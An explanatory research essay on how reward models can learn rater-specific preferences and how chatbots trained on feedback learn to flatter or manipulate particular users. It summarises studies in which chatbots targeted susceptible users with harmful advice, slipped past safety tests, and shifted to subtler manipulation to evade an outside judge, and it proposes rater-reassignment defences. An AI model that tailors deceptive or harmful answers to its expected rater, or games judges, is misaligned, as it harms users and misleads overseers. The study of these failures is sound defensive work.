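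This is good evidence that a reward model can learn preferences that generalize beyond its own raters, but weaker evidence about comparisons rated by the prompt's author. The model could fit the average taste of its training labelers, and the 2.8 points may partly reflect that. But customers wrote most of the prompts, so the model had little opportunity to apply one labeler's taste to one style of prompt. If OpenAI had asked its labelers to write every prompt and judge by personal taste, the difference could have been larger.

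### The closest test of the mechanism

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the general problem in terms of causal inference. When people write their own prompts, their goals and background are a confounder, a common cause of both what they ask and which answers they like. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics and prefer technical answers. A reward model trained on their ratings may learn to favor jargon on these topics, even when the question comes from a patient who might want plain language.

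Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a version of this with Anthropic's data, in which raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others, with different prompts for each goal. Another team had added artificial labels showing which answer each goal would favor on the other goal's prompts. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often a rater's goal matched the type of prompt, from half the time (no connection) to always. They trained reward models on 30,000 comparisons at each level and included the rater's goal in the models' input.

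| How often goal and prompt type matched in training | Accuracy when they match | Accuracy when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% |

As the connection between prompts and goals grew stronger, the simplest reward model predicted choices better on the prompts that usually went with a goal and worse on the others. An ordinary test set, with the same connection as the training data, would show only the improvement.

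Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also trained a second network to predict the rater's goal from the first network's internal representation of the text, and trained the first network to make that prediction harder. At a 90% match, this raised accuracy on the mismatched prompts from 55.9% to 58.9%. At 100% it didn't help, because the training data had no mismatched examples from which the model could learn which information to keep.

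The experiment supports the idea that a link between prompts and raters can distort a reward model. But it varied the type of request, which is a much stronger signal than a greeting, and it used two broad goals instead of individual tastes. The models were also given the rater's goal, so they didn't have to infer it from the prompt. Guessing the rater from style is a different task, and these figures don't measure how well a model would do it.

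No published study appears to have measured the effect of style directly. A researcher could do so by training a reward model on author-rated comparisons, then adding Maya's greeting and punctuation to other people's prompts while keeping the requests and both answers the same. If the scores shifted in favor of the answers Maya usually prefers, but did not in a model trained without her comparisons, the first model would have learned to apply her taste to people who write like her.

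## What a model gains by guessing who will rate it

Suppose ten people each write a tenth of a chatbot's prompts and rate the answers to their own prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. For each prompt, the chatbot can give a correct answer or a flattering one that is wrong. One of the ten, Theo, rates flattering answers 1.0 and correct ones 0.6. The other nine rate flattering answers 0.3 and correct ones 0.8.

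| What the chatbot does | Theo's rating | Rating from each of the other nine | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters everyone | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Answers everyone correctly | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Flatters Theo and answers the others correctly | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.82 |

If the chatbot can't tell from the prompts who wrote them, it does best by answering everyone correctly. If it always recognizes Theo, it can raise its mean rating from 0.78 to 0.82.

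The model is usually unsure who wrote a prompt, so let p be the probability that Theo did. Flattery scores 0.4 more than a correct answer if he did and 0.5 less if he didn't. Its expected score is therefore higher only when 0.4p is greater than 0.5(1 − p), which requires p to exceed 5/9, or about 56%.

Suppose the chatbot's recognizer names the right person 64% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine people. Patel and colleagues' best classifier identified WildChat users at about that rate, from a much longer list. When the recognizer names Theo, it is right 64% of the time, so flattery gets an average rating of 0.748 and a correct answer gets 0.672. It names Theo for one prompt in ten, so the mean rating rises by a tenth of the difference, or about 0.008, which is a fifth of the gain from perfect recognition. If the recognizer were right only half the time, with its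 errors still spread evenly, it would bring no gain.

The gain also depends on whether the system can tell which of its guesses are right. Suppose 60% of each person's prompts contain an unmistakable habit and the rest contain no clue. A recognizer that guesses at random on the rest will again be right 64% of the time. But the chatbot can now limit its flattery of Theo to prompts that contain his habit, and the mean rating rises by 0.024, three times as much as before.

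These gains are small compared with the damage to the answers. With the 64% recognizer, the mean rating rises by about 1%, while one answer in ten becomes false. More than a third of the false answers go to people who would have preferred the correct one. A developer who tracks only the mean rating would see a slight improvement, or no change if noise hid it.

A small gain may also be too weak to change the policy much, because a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. With the usual penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's expected rating and β is the penalty's strength, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the chatbot initially flatters 1% of the time and β is 0.1. If it is certain that Theo wrote the prompt, training raises the chance of flattery to 36%. If it is only 64% sure, the chance rises to 2.1%.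 With a weaker penalty, β = 0.02, the same 64% confidence raises it to 31%.

### A general limit

These figures depend on the ten raters' tastes. Whatever their tastes, the amount a prompt's style reveals about its rater limits the model's gain. To separate style from content, we hold the request fixed and assume that style doesn't affect how a given person rates a given answer. Maya, for example, would like a short answer about cats equally well whether or not she had typed "Hiya".

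Mutual information measures how much the style reveals. Write P(z) for the probability that person z is the rater, and P(z | s) for that probability once the style s is known. The mutual information is then

I = Σ_s P(s) Σ_z P(z | s) ln[P(z | s) / P(z)].

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the style shifts the probabilities. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. I is zero if the style reveals nothing about the rater, and ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, if the style always identifies which of ten equally likely raters it is.

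For ratings between 0 and 1, knowing the style can raise the mean rating by at most √(I/2).

The proof compares the people who write in one style with the whole pool. The total variation distance between the two groups is

d = ½ Σ_z |P(z | s) − P(z)|,

which is the amount of probability that has to move from some raters to others to turn one distribution into the other. Because ratings lie between 0 and 1, any answer's mean rating differs between the groups by at most d. Take the best answer for people who write in this style. The whole pool would rate it at most d lower, and the pool's own favorite does at least as well as that. Knowing the style therefore gains at most d, averaged over all styles.

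The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, by which d is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. An average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, and the average KL divergence over all styles is I, so the gain is at most √(I/2). Xu (2020), in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, proves the corresponding limits for any decision with bounded losses. A cruder proof that allows an error of d for each of the two answers separately gives √(2I), a valid limit but twice as large.

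Even the tighter limit is usually far above the real gain. The table also includes Maya, who wanted short answers, and Omar, who wanted long ones. They differed in how often they wrote "Hiya". For them, the model's chance of giving the preferred length rises from 50% to 69%, a gain of 19 percentage points.

| Example | Mutual information (nats) | Limit, √(I/2) | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya and Omar, greeting only | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
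| Ten raters, recognizer right 64% of the time | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.008 |
| Ten raters, perfect recognition | 2.30 | 1.07 | 0.04 |

The limit of 1.07 is no use to a developer, since no mean rating can rise by more than 1. It is loose because it has to cover raters who disagree completely. Suppose each of the ten raters gave a 1 to a different answer and a 0 to all the others. A model that recognized the rater 64% of the time would then raise its mean rating from 0.1 to 0.64. Dong and colleagues' comparisons showed that real raters agree far more than that.

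The limit is more useful when the style reveals almost nothing about the rater. If I is below 0.0002 nats, the gain can't exceed 0.01, whatever the raters' tastes. If the developer draws the rater at random without regard to the prompt, I is zero and the model gains nothing.

### Training on simulated users

The arithmetic shows what a model could gain by recognizing its rater, but not whether training would teach it to do so. The most direct evidence comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to earn the equivalent of a thumbs-up from simulated users. Before this experiment, the model had already gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests.

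Another language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot on both groups with KTO, a method that learns from individual examples labeled good or bad instead of from comparisons. Then they collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process until the ratings leveled off.

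The experiments used four settings: conversations about personal problems, bookings with a faulty tool, advice about trying something risky, and political questions. In the first version, every simulated user would reward a harmful answer. The chatbot learned to behave harmfully in all four within a few rounds of training.

Williams and colleagues then mixed two types of user in the conversations about personal problems. Susceptible users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior, and the others rewarded sound advice. Each conversation came with a background note giving the user's age, job, history and character traits. The traits suggested that susceptible users were easily persuaded by the chatbot and that the others were independent.

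Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The ten-rater example works the same way, but here the targeted users are rarer and the clues that identify them are clearer. A chatbot gets the highest mean rating by treating the two types of user differently, and training produced this behavior without anyone intending it.

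Public safety tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior in this setting, even when they made up three quarters of the data. But it did improve the scores on those tests, so a developer who relied on them could have concluded that the problem was solved.

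### Which clues were enough

A note that describes a user as easily persuaded is almost an instruction to the chatbot, so Williams and colleagues tried other clues in the same setting, this time with equal numbers of susceptible and non-susceptible users.

| Clue to the user's type | Result |
|---|---|
| Favorite color in the background note | The chatbot learned to target users, faster than with character traits |
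| No note, but an opening message that makes the type fairly clear | It learned faster than with character traits |
| No note, and an opening message that makes the type hard to tell | It struggled to separate the types after one message but not after two |
| No note, and identical opening messages | It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others |

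The color result is the closest to Maya's greeting. A person's favorite color has no bearing on what advice they need, but the chatbot learned to use it because susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. Williams and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have learned more slowly from character traits because a model takes extra care at first when it reads that someone is gullible.

Because the openings were identical, the chatbot had to infer the user's type from what they wrote next. A model could do the same with Anthropic's crowdworkers, who also judged replies over several turns.

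The chatbot also made many mistakes in that test. About 21% of its harmful conversations were with users who weren't susceptible. If it harmed each group at the same rates but only 2% of users were susceptible, 93% of its harmful conversations would be with users who weren't, and those users would rate them badly. For this reason, Williams and colleagues expected the rates to change with the mix of users.

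A clue has to be stronger when targets are rarer. If 2% of users share Theo's taste, the odds that a given user does are 1 to 49. With the ratings from the ten-rater example, flattery raises the expected rating when those odds are better than 5 to 4, so the clue has to be about 61 times as common among these users as among the rest. A trait in a background note can easily be that reliable. But "Hiya" was only nine times as common in Maya's prompts as in Omar's, and a clue of that strength would raise the probability from 2% to about 16%.

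The result for 2% of users shows that a chatbot can target a small minority when the clues are strong. The tests with weaker clues used a population split in half, so no test combined rare targets with the weak clues that a rater's writing habits usually provide.

### From simulated users to paid raters

Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators are normally harder to exploit than users, because the model has no information about who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but can't adapt them to one person. The main exception they name is annotators who talk to the model themselves, as in Anthropic's 2022 data, because these conversations can reveal information about the annotator that the model could use. This is the central worry about author-rated comparisons, but Williams and colleagues did not test it on annotators.

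The simulated users were easier to target than a pool of real raters would be. There were only two types, so the chatbot had to learn a single distinction, and every user of a type added evidence about it. To serve 100 raters with 100 different tastes, a model would have to learn each person's taste from that person's ratings alone. The two types also rewarded strongly opposed kinds of answer, as the researchers had instructed, whereas real raters mostly agree.

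Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their settings are unrealistic. They didn't use real people because repeated training on real feedback would have been expensive and, when the answers were harmful, ethically doubtful. In their view, the results matter as long as a small share of real users reward harmful answers. That is a reasonable defense for a chatbot with millions of users. For the results to matter in a pool of 40 paid raters, one person would need to have unusual tastes and supply enough ratings for a model to learn from.

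The main experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Williams and colleagues also found that Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters learned harmful behavior from the same kind of feedback. A larger model may detect fainter clues about its rater, but its safety training may also be more robust, so it could plausibly be more or less likely to learn such behavior.

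### When writing style is the clue

In a later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested the effect of model size and found that it depended on the setting. They adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. The researchers scored the harmfulness of each model's answers to susceptible and non-susceptible users and recorded the largest gap between the two during training.

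In two of the settings, the only clue in the prompt was how the user wrote. Users asking for advice differed in how much they seemed to want validation, and users asking political questions differed in how entrenched their views sounded. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's size and the gap. A correlation of +1 would mean that the larger the model, the more it targeted susceptible users, and −1 would mean the reverse.

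| Setting | Clue to the user's type | Correlation between size and targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Personal problems, with a therapist chatbot | Character traits in the prompt | −0.84 |
| Advice about risky behavior | Validation-seeking style | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Entrenched style | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer when the prompt described the user as vulnerable, but more exploitative when they had to infer the user's type from style. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and targeting. The correlation came close to the one in the therapist setting only after they also added the character traits and wrote both user types' messages in the same style. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings, but are also better at picking up a subtle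 tone and exploiting it.

This is the most relevant evidence on whether a model can learn from feedback to treat people differently because of how they write. But unlike an arbitrary cue such as "Hiya", a validation-seeking tone is a clue to what the person wants to hear, so a model can respond to it without having learned that such people give high ratings. The researchers also used a language model to rewrite some messages because the originals didn't differ enough in style.

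Safety training accounted for the good behavior of the larger models in the therapist setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it targeted susceptible users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. Targeting also depended on the training method. Eshuijs and colleagues generated five answers to each prompt and trained the model on the differences in their ratings, so training could reinforce only behavior that the model already showed fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked the best-rated conversations from a larger batch that covered many prompts, so a rare harmful answer was more likely to enter the training data.

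In the therapist setting, models could also earn high ratings safely, for example by asking the user questions. Even when feedback rewards harm, a model doesn't have to cause it if a harmless answer is rated as highly. In the ten-rater example, if Theo rated a correct answer 1.0 for its friendly tone, the model would gain nothing by flattering him.

The same doubts about simulated users apply here. The model that supplied the ratings agreed poorly with a second model doing the same job. The largest of the 11 chatbots had 14 billion parameters, and all were from older model families, so the trend may not continue in the largest current models.

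### Evidence from real feedback

Studies of real users support part of this account. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find those that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

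In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received more thumbs-ups than average. So real users sometimes reward answers that may harm them, as Williams and colleagues had to assume. The comparison doesn't show that the ratings caused Claude's behavior, or that Claude treated people differently based on how they were likely to rate it.

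Real feedback has also taught a chatbot a habit that it used with everyone. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to earn more "Love" reactions. The model began to overuse affectionate goodbyes, which had often earned that reaction before. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version that gave the reactions the most weight.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also offers evidence that current models can adapt to a vulnerable person without any training on that person's ratings. The researchers had 15 models act as a company's chat assistant. They recorded which option each model recommended by default in 540 everyday decisions with two options, then told it to promote the other. Each customer's message included one sentence that either described the customer's situation, such as being short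 of money, or stated the opposite.

Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money worries to promote the company's option. In the nine open models, being short of money raised the rate of such replies by 10.4 percentage points compared with the matching messages, and distress raised it by 6.7 points. Two recent GPT models showed no significant targeting of this kind, so greater ability doesn't inevitably lead to it. The models had a goal in their instructions, and the customers stated their situation outright. But to get a high rating from Maya, a model has to work out both what she likes and that she is the one judging.

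### Personalization and exploitation

Adapting an answer to the person who asked for it often helps them. Suppose the ten raters want help with emails, and the chatbot can write a casual draft or a formal one, both good. Theo gives the casual draft 1.0 and the formal one 0.6, while the other nine each give them 0.3 and 0.8. If the chatbot recognizes Theo and gives him the casual draft he wants, the mean rating rises from 0.78 to 0.82. The ratings are the same as in the first example, where one of the answers was false. A reward model trained only on ratings can't distinguish the two cases, so a developer has to check separately whether the answers are true.

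Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to define manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) organizes them around four questions: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts on that incentive through something like planning, whether people are unaware of the influence, and whether it harms them. The paper describes difficulties with using any of the four in a definition. An incentive exists in both of Theo's cases, since the mean rating rises by the same amount, so it can't distinguish them. Lack of awareness isn't enough to establish manipulation either, because Maya might never notice that she gets shorter answers than her colleagues, without being harmed.

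Harm seems the most important of the four, but measuring it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues point out that the person's earlier state is a poor baseline, because people change without being manipulated, often for the better. For example, measured against that baseline, a chatbot that talks Theo out of a false belief has changed him more than one that flatters him.

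Jiang and colleagues used a narrower test that applies to a single reply. They counted a reply as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the option the company wanted. Expressing sympathy, explaining the costs, or using the situation to argue against the company's option didn't count. For example, if a customer who is short of money can choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher, it is exploitative to recommend the voucher because of the shortage, but recommending the refund for that reason is good personal advice.

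Drawing even this line takes judgment. Two people who labeled 300 replies by hand agreed closely on whether a reply promoted the company's option (a kappa of 0.90) but less closely on whether it exploited the customer's situation (0.69). The test also requires knowing what the model would have recommended without the company's goal.

A developer could apply that baseline to feedback by comparing a model's answers to the same request with and without the clues to who wrote the request. If removing "Hiya" changes only the length of the answer about cats, the model may have learned a harmless preference. If it changes a fact or removes a warning, the model is probably adapting to the expected rater in a way that makes the answer worse. The request has to stay the same because different stated needs can justify different advice.

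Even otherwise harmless personalization can be a mistake when the raters are paid. Maya judges answers on behalf of the people who will use the chatbot, so her taste for brevity is useful only as evidence about theirs. An assistant that learns to give Maya short answers serves her well if she is its user, but it makes a mistake if it also shortens its answers to Ines about her mortgage because Maya prefers brevity.

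## Giving comparisons to someone other than the prompt's author

Williams and colleagues expect a model to exploit only the weaknesses that paid annotators share, unless the annotators talk to the model themselves. A developer can avoid this exception by having people rate only conversations they didn't take part in.

When someone other than the prompt's author rates the answers, a model may recognize the author perfectly without getting better ratings for it. Rewriting prompts to disguise their author helps only while models can't identify the author from the rewritten version, and models keep getting better at recognizing writers.

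### Drawing the rater

A developer could organize the work like this:

1. Annotators write prompts. If the developer wants longer conversations, the author finishes the whole conversation before anyone rates it.
2. The developer strips out whatever identifies the author apart from the text itself, such as the account name, location, time of writing and earlier chats.
3. The policy writes two answers, with no information about who will judge them.
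4. A computer draws a rater from the pool, giving each person the same chance, and makes a fresh draw for every comparison.
5. The developer records who wrote the prompt, whom the computer drew and who else was in the pool, and keeps this record out of the models' input.

The fresh draw in step 4 is easy to get wrong. If the computer draws a rater only once for each author, all of Maya's prompts might go to Omar, and "Hiya" would then identify Omar as reliably as it used to identify Maya, even though the draw was random. Skipping can also undo the draw. If raters may pass on prompts that don't interest them, people who like cats will end up rating more of the questions about cats, and the topic will again be a clue to the rater. The developer should at least log every skip.

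The record in step 5 is often missing. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that rater IDs are not reliably available in preference data. Even a carefully designed study can lack them. In *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 40 annotators judge how satisfied the user was in 6,800 existing dialogues about shopping, bookings and films. They assigned the dialogues at random within each language to keep the standard consistent across different kinds of conversation. At least three people judged each dialogue, and a fourth checked it if all three disagreed. But the researchers recorded no information about the annotators, so nobody can check how evenly the work was divided or whether one person's taste stands out. A random code number for each rater would have allowed both checks without revealing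 names.

### What the draw removes

If every person in the pool has the same chance of rating every prompt, the mutual information between prompt and rater is zero. In the example with ten raters, the chance that Theo is judging stays at 1/10 on every prompt, well below the 5/9 needed for flattery to increase the expected reward, so the chatbot does best by answering everyone correctly.

The mean rating is 0.78, down from 0.82 for a chatbot that recognizes Theo and flatters him. A developer who looked only at the mean rating would conclude that reassignment had made the chatbot worse, even though the share of false answers fell from one in ten to zero.

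The draw has the same effect on the reward model. In the example with Maya and Omar, short answers won 74% of comparisons after "Hiya" when each author rated their own prompts. If the two are equally likely to rate any prompt, the figure is 50%, and the greeting no longer helps predict the choice.

A prompt's style can still affect which response is preferred when someone other than its author does the rating. A stranger who reads "Hiya" may think the writer is in a casual mood and wants a short answer. If most raters read it that way, the reward model will still learn to favor short answers after the greeting. This isn't an annotator artifact, because the model has learned how people in general respond to the greeting.

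### Swaps, teams and pools

Developers can send a prompt to someone other than its author in several ways, and some protect much less than others. The table compares six arrangements for 20 people who share the work equally. It assumes the worst case, in which the model always recognizes the author and has learned the arrangement. The last column gives the limit that follows directly from the total variation distance, for ratings between 0 and 1.

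| Who rates the prompt | Chance of naming the rater correctly | Mutual information (nats) | Most that the mean rating can rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | 100% | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| A fixed partner, who swaps prompts with the author | 100% | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| One of the four others in the author's team of five | 25% | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Any of the 19 other people | 5.3% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Any of the 20, including the author | 5% | 0 | 0 |
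| Any of ten people who only rate, while the other ten only write | 10% | 0 | 0 |

A fixed swap leaves the artifact as strong as before. If Maya and Omar always rate each other's prompts, Maya's "Hiya" becomes a sign that Omar is judging, and long answers win 74% of the comparisons that contain it. The reward model will learn to favor long answers for people who write like Maya, which goes against her own taste.

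Drawing the rater at random from everyone except the author leaks a little information about the rater's identity, because a model that recognizes Maya as the author can rule her out. With N people, her chance of being the rater falls from 1/N to zero, and the others split that probability equally. The total variation distance is therefore 1/N, or 0.05 for 20 people, and the mutual information is ln[N/(N − 1)]. This leak is harmless in the ten-rater example, where Theo's chance of being the rater is zero on his own prompts and 1/9 on everyone else's, both far below 5/9.

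The leak grows if one person does much of the work. Suppose Maya writes 40% of the prompts, the computer randomly picks her to rate 40% of everyone else's, and many people share the remaining writing and rating. She then rates none of the prompts that sound like her and 40% of those that don't. The average total variation distance is 0.19, almost four times as large as for 20 people who share the work equally.

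Including the author in the draw removes this leak completely. One comparison in 20 will then be rated by the prompt's author, but the model can't identify which ones. A developer who wants no author-rated comparisons can have some people only write and others only rate, much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

As a compromise, the prompt's author can rate the answers along with two people chosen at random. If Theo wrote the prompt, a flattering answer averages (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3, or 0.53, and a correct one averages 0.73. The chatbot therefore scores higher by telling the truth, even when it is certain that Theo is one of the raters. This works because few people share Theo's taste and the three ratings count equally. Using three raters triples the cost of rating, but some developers already pay for that many judgments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of comparisons, required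 three to five independent annotators for each item.

### Links that survive reassignment

Reassigning the opening prompt is not enough if the rater writes the rest of the conversation. The annotators for *Community Alignment* wrote the later turns even when the conversation began with a prepared prompt. The median annotator made about 2.6 comparisons per conversation, so roughly 60% of the comparisons in conversations with prepared prompts came after the rater had written something.

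*HelpSteer3-Preference* avoids this by using existing conversations. For its code and multilingual parts, the researchers took users' messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chats people had shared online. A model wrote new versions of the assistant's earlier replies, and annotators judged only the last turn, so the rater's own words and earlier choices never enter the text. However, a user's second message was a reaction to the original answer and may fit the new one badly.

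Developers also have good reason to match prompts with raters, because someone who can't read Hindi can't judge a Hindi answer. Zhang and colleagues assigned *Community Alignment*'s annotators in India to Hindi or English, whichever they knew better, and used native speakers in the other four countries. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the company Translated supplied the annotators for the multilingual part and Scale AI supplied those for the rest, so a prompt in French shows that the annotators came from Translated.

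If the developer draws each prompt's rater at random within a group, the prompt reveals only the rater's group. With G groups, the mutual information between prompt and rater can't exceed ln G. Sun and colleagues' dialogues were about half Chinese and half English, so if each annotator worked in only one language, a dialogue revealed at most 0.69 nats about its rater. The word "Hiya" in a prompt would reveal nothing more about the rater, because everyone in the group is equally likely to judge that prompt.

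Whether the remaining link does harm depends on what the groups want. French raters' tastes are probably a fair guide to what French users like. But chemists who judge all the questions about chemistry may teach a model to answer in jargon, even when a worried parent asks about bleach. A developer could send a small share of each group's prompts to capable people outside that group. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment, a training method that discouraged such links helped when a tenth of the comparisons broke the pattern, and failed when none did.

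The time of collection can also link prompts to raters. Zhang and colleagues gathered their data in two waves, the first in April and May 2025 and the second in September and October. They recruited the second wave from groups that were scarce in the first. If they had reassigned prompts within each wave, a question about an event in September would still have indicated a rater from the second wave.

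In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found signs that a reward model can learn this kind of grouping. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the annotators in PRISM, and did the same for the English part of *Community Alignment*. Each annotator's comparisons were used to train 20 of the models but not the other five. The researchers then measured how much more probability the 20 models gave to the annotator's actual choice than the other five did. A large difference suggests that the 20 models memorized the choice instead of learning a rule that predicts it.

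In *Community Alignment*, annotators with no more than a secondary education stood out because models that hadn't trained on their comparisons predicted them much less well. Nearly all of them came from the second wave, and neither their English nor their topics differed noticeably from other annotators'. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized these annotators' education level through their prompts and preferences. But the analysis shows only an association. The same pattern would appear if these annotators chose less consistently, since a model can fit an arbitrary choice only by memorizing it. In PRISM, facts about the annotators mattered much less.

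Feedback from ordinary users is the hardest to reassign. Developers want it partly because users understand their own questions. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that prompts have become so varied that annotators may not know the subject. It proposes having users compare answers from two different models, while the developer tracks each user's choices to estimate how attentive they are. To reassign such a comparison, the developer would have to show a private conversation to a stranger. Deleting the user's name would offer limited protection, since other details can also identify someone. The developer could ask for permission, but users who agree to share their chats may ask about different things from those who refuse.

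### Adding an outside judge

A developer could keep users' conversations away from strangers by having another model judge them. Williams and colleagues tested a partial version of this, in which simulated users still rated the chatbot, but GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, could veto harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. They had expected this to work well, since any outsider could see that a chatbot shouldn't encourage someone to take drugs, even if the user likes the answer.

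The veto often reduced harmful behavior, but less than the researchers had hoped. In the setting where the booking tool always failed, the chatbot stopped claiming that it had booked the trip and instead learned to talk users out of going, which the judge was less likely to catch. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained.

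These results are only weak evidence against full reassignment. The outside judge could only remove conversations, and the users' ratings still decided which of the remaining ones the chatbot was trained to imitate. Training therefore still rewarded the chatbot for working out what a particular user wanted, as long as the judge did not remove the conversation. Under full reassignment, the user's rating would have no effect on training.

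### Weaknesses that most raters share

Reassignment protects against unusual raters by averaging them with everyone else, so it can't help when the average itself is skewed. Suppose six of the ten raters have Theo's taste. A flattering answer then earns an average of 0.72 and a correct one 0.68, regardless of who wrote the prompt, so the policy will flatter everybody.

If authors rated their own comparisons, a chatbot that recognized each author would flatter the six who like it and tell the other four the truth, so 60% of its answers would be false. Giving the comparisons to other people raises that share to 100% once more than 5/9 of the ratings come from people who reward flattery. A single person could supply that many ratings. If Theo alone made 60% of the judgments, the averages would again be 0.72 and 0.68.

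Giving everyone an equal chance in step 4 prevents this, but real projects often let people work as much as they like. OpenAssistant gave its volunteers points for completed tasks and ranked them on daily, weekly and monthly leaderboards, which helps get work done but spreads it unevenly. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the values and interests of the most active volunteers are probably overrepresented in the data.

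In the simulated-user experiments, public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change even when every user rewarded harmful answers. Such tests may therefore miss a chatbot that flatters everyone, even though it should be easier to catch than one that flatters only one person.

Real raters share weaknesses. Bai and colleagues told Anthropic's crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Clicking a link would have exposed the problem, but few people do that. The reward models trained on these choices had a similar weakness. In one test, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing, and the other confidently says that there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 of their votes. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The reward models scored the confident answer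 much higher. This was the worst failure in the test, and the researchers had written both answers, so it may exaggerate how often the models made such mistakes.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarizes earlier research that found several such tendencies. People overestimate how factual assertive answers are, and they prefer answers that agree with their own views. Models trained or prompted to imitate human judgments favor longer answers. Human and AI judges share several biases, so replacing the human raters with a model would not necessarily help.

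Chen, Zheng and Zhu's reanalysis of the PRISM ratings also suggests that shared tastes matter much more than individual ones, at least for prediction. Information about the participant improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled preferences improved them by 1.11 points. Giving comparisons to someone else would not remove any of the preferences in the pooled model. Participants did differ consistently, especially in how much they valued length, but each had held too few conversations to estimate their individual taste well.

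Some weaknesses come from what raters can't see. In the booking setting, the user saw the conversation but not the booking tool's error message, so a false claim of success looked like good service. A stranger who read the same conversation would be fooled too. Williams and colleagues also mention Wen and colleagues (2024), in which human feedback led models to mislead outside annotators about factual and coding questions. The remedy is to give raters more information, such as the tool's log or the results of running the code.

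Adding raters doesn't cancel such errors if most raters lean the same way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't express a settled preference, because people make up an opinion on the spot or read the question differently. In two datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency pushed the results in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. A random draw would still reproduce these problems, because it samples the pool's judgments fairly whether or not they are sound.

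### Checking a dataset for leaks

No published study has tested reassignment. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) describes the closest thing to a paired comparison, a collection of dialogues that were each rated by the people who took part. Three people who hadn't taken part then answered the same questions about each dialogue, with instructions to judge as if they were the user, so that the researchers could compare the two sets of evaluations. A test of reassignment would also train a model on each set.

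A developer can check an existing dataset for leaks if it includes rater IDs. The simplest check is to remove repeated prompts, train a classifier to predict the rater from the prompt and any earlier turns, and test it on prompts it hasn't seen. If prompts were assigned to raters at random and 20 raters shared the work equally, the classifier should be right about 5% of the time.

The developer can also use the classifier's probabilities to estimate how much information about the rater leaks. To do this, they average the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the actual rater on each new prompt. With 20 equally likely raters, guessing gives ln 20, or 3.00. If the classifier averages 2.6, the prompts reveal at least 0.4 nats about who is judging. To measure how much of this comes from routing, the developer can shuffle the rater IDs within each language and subject and repeat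 the test. Whatever the classifier can still predict comes from the routing, and the rest comes from style, narrower topics or some other habit.

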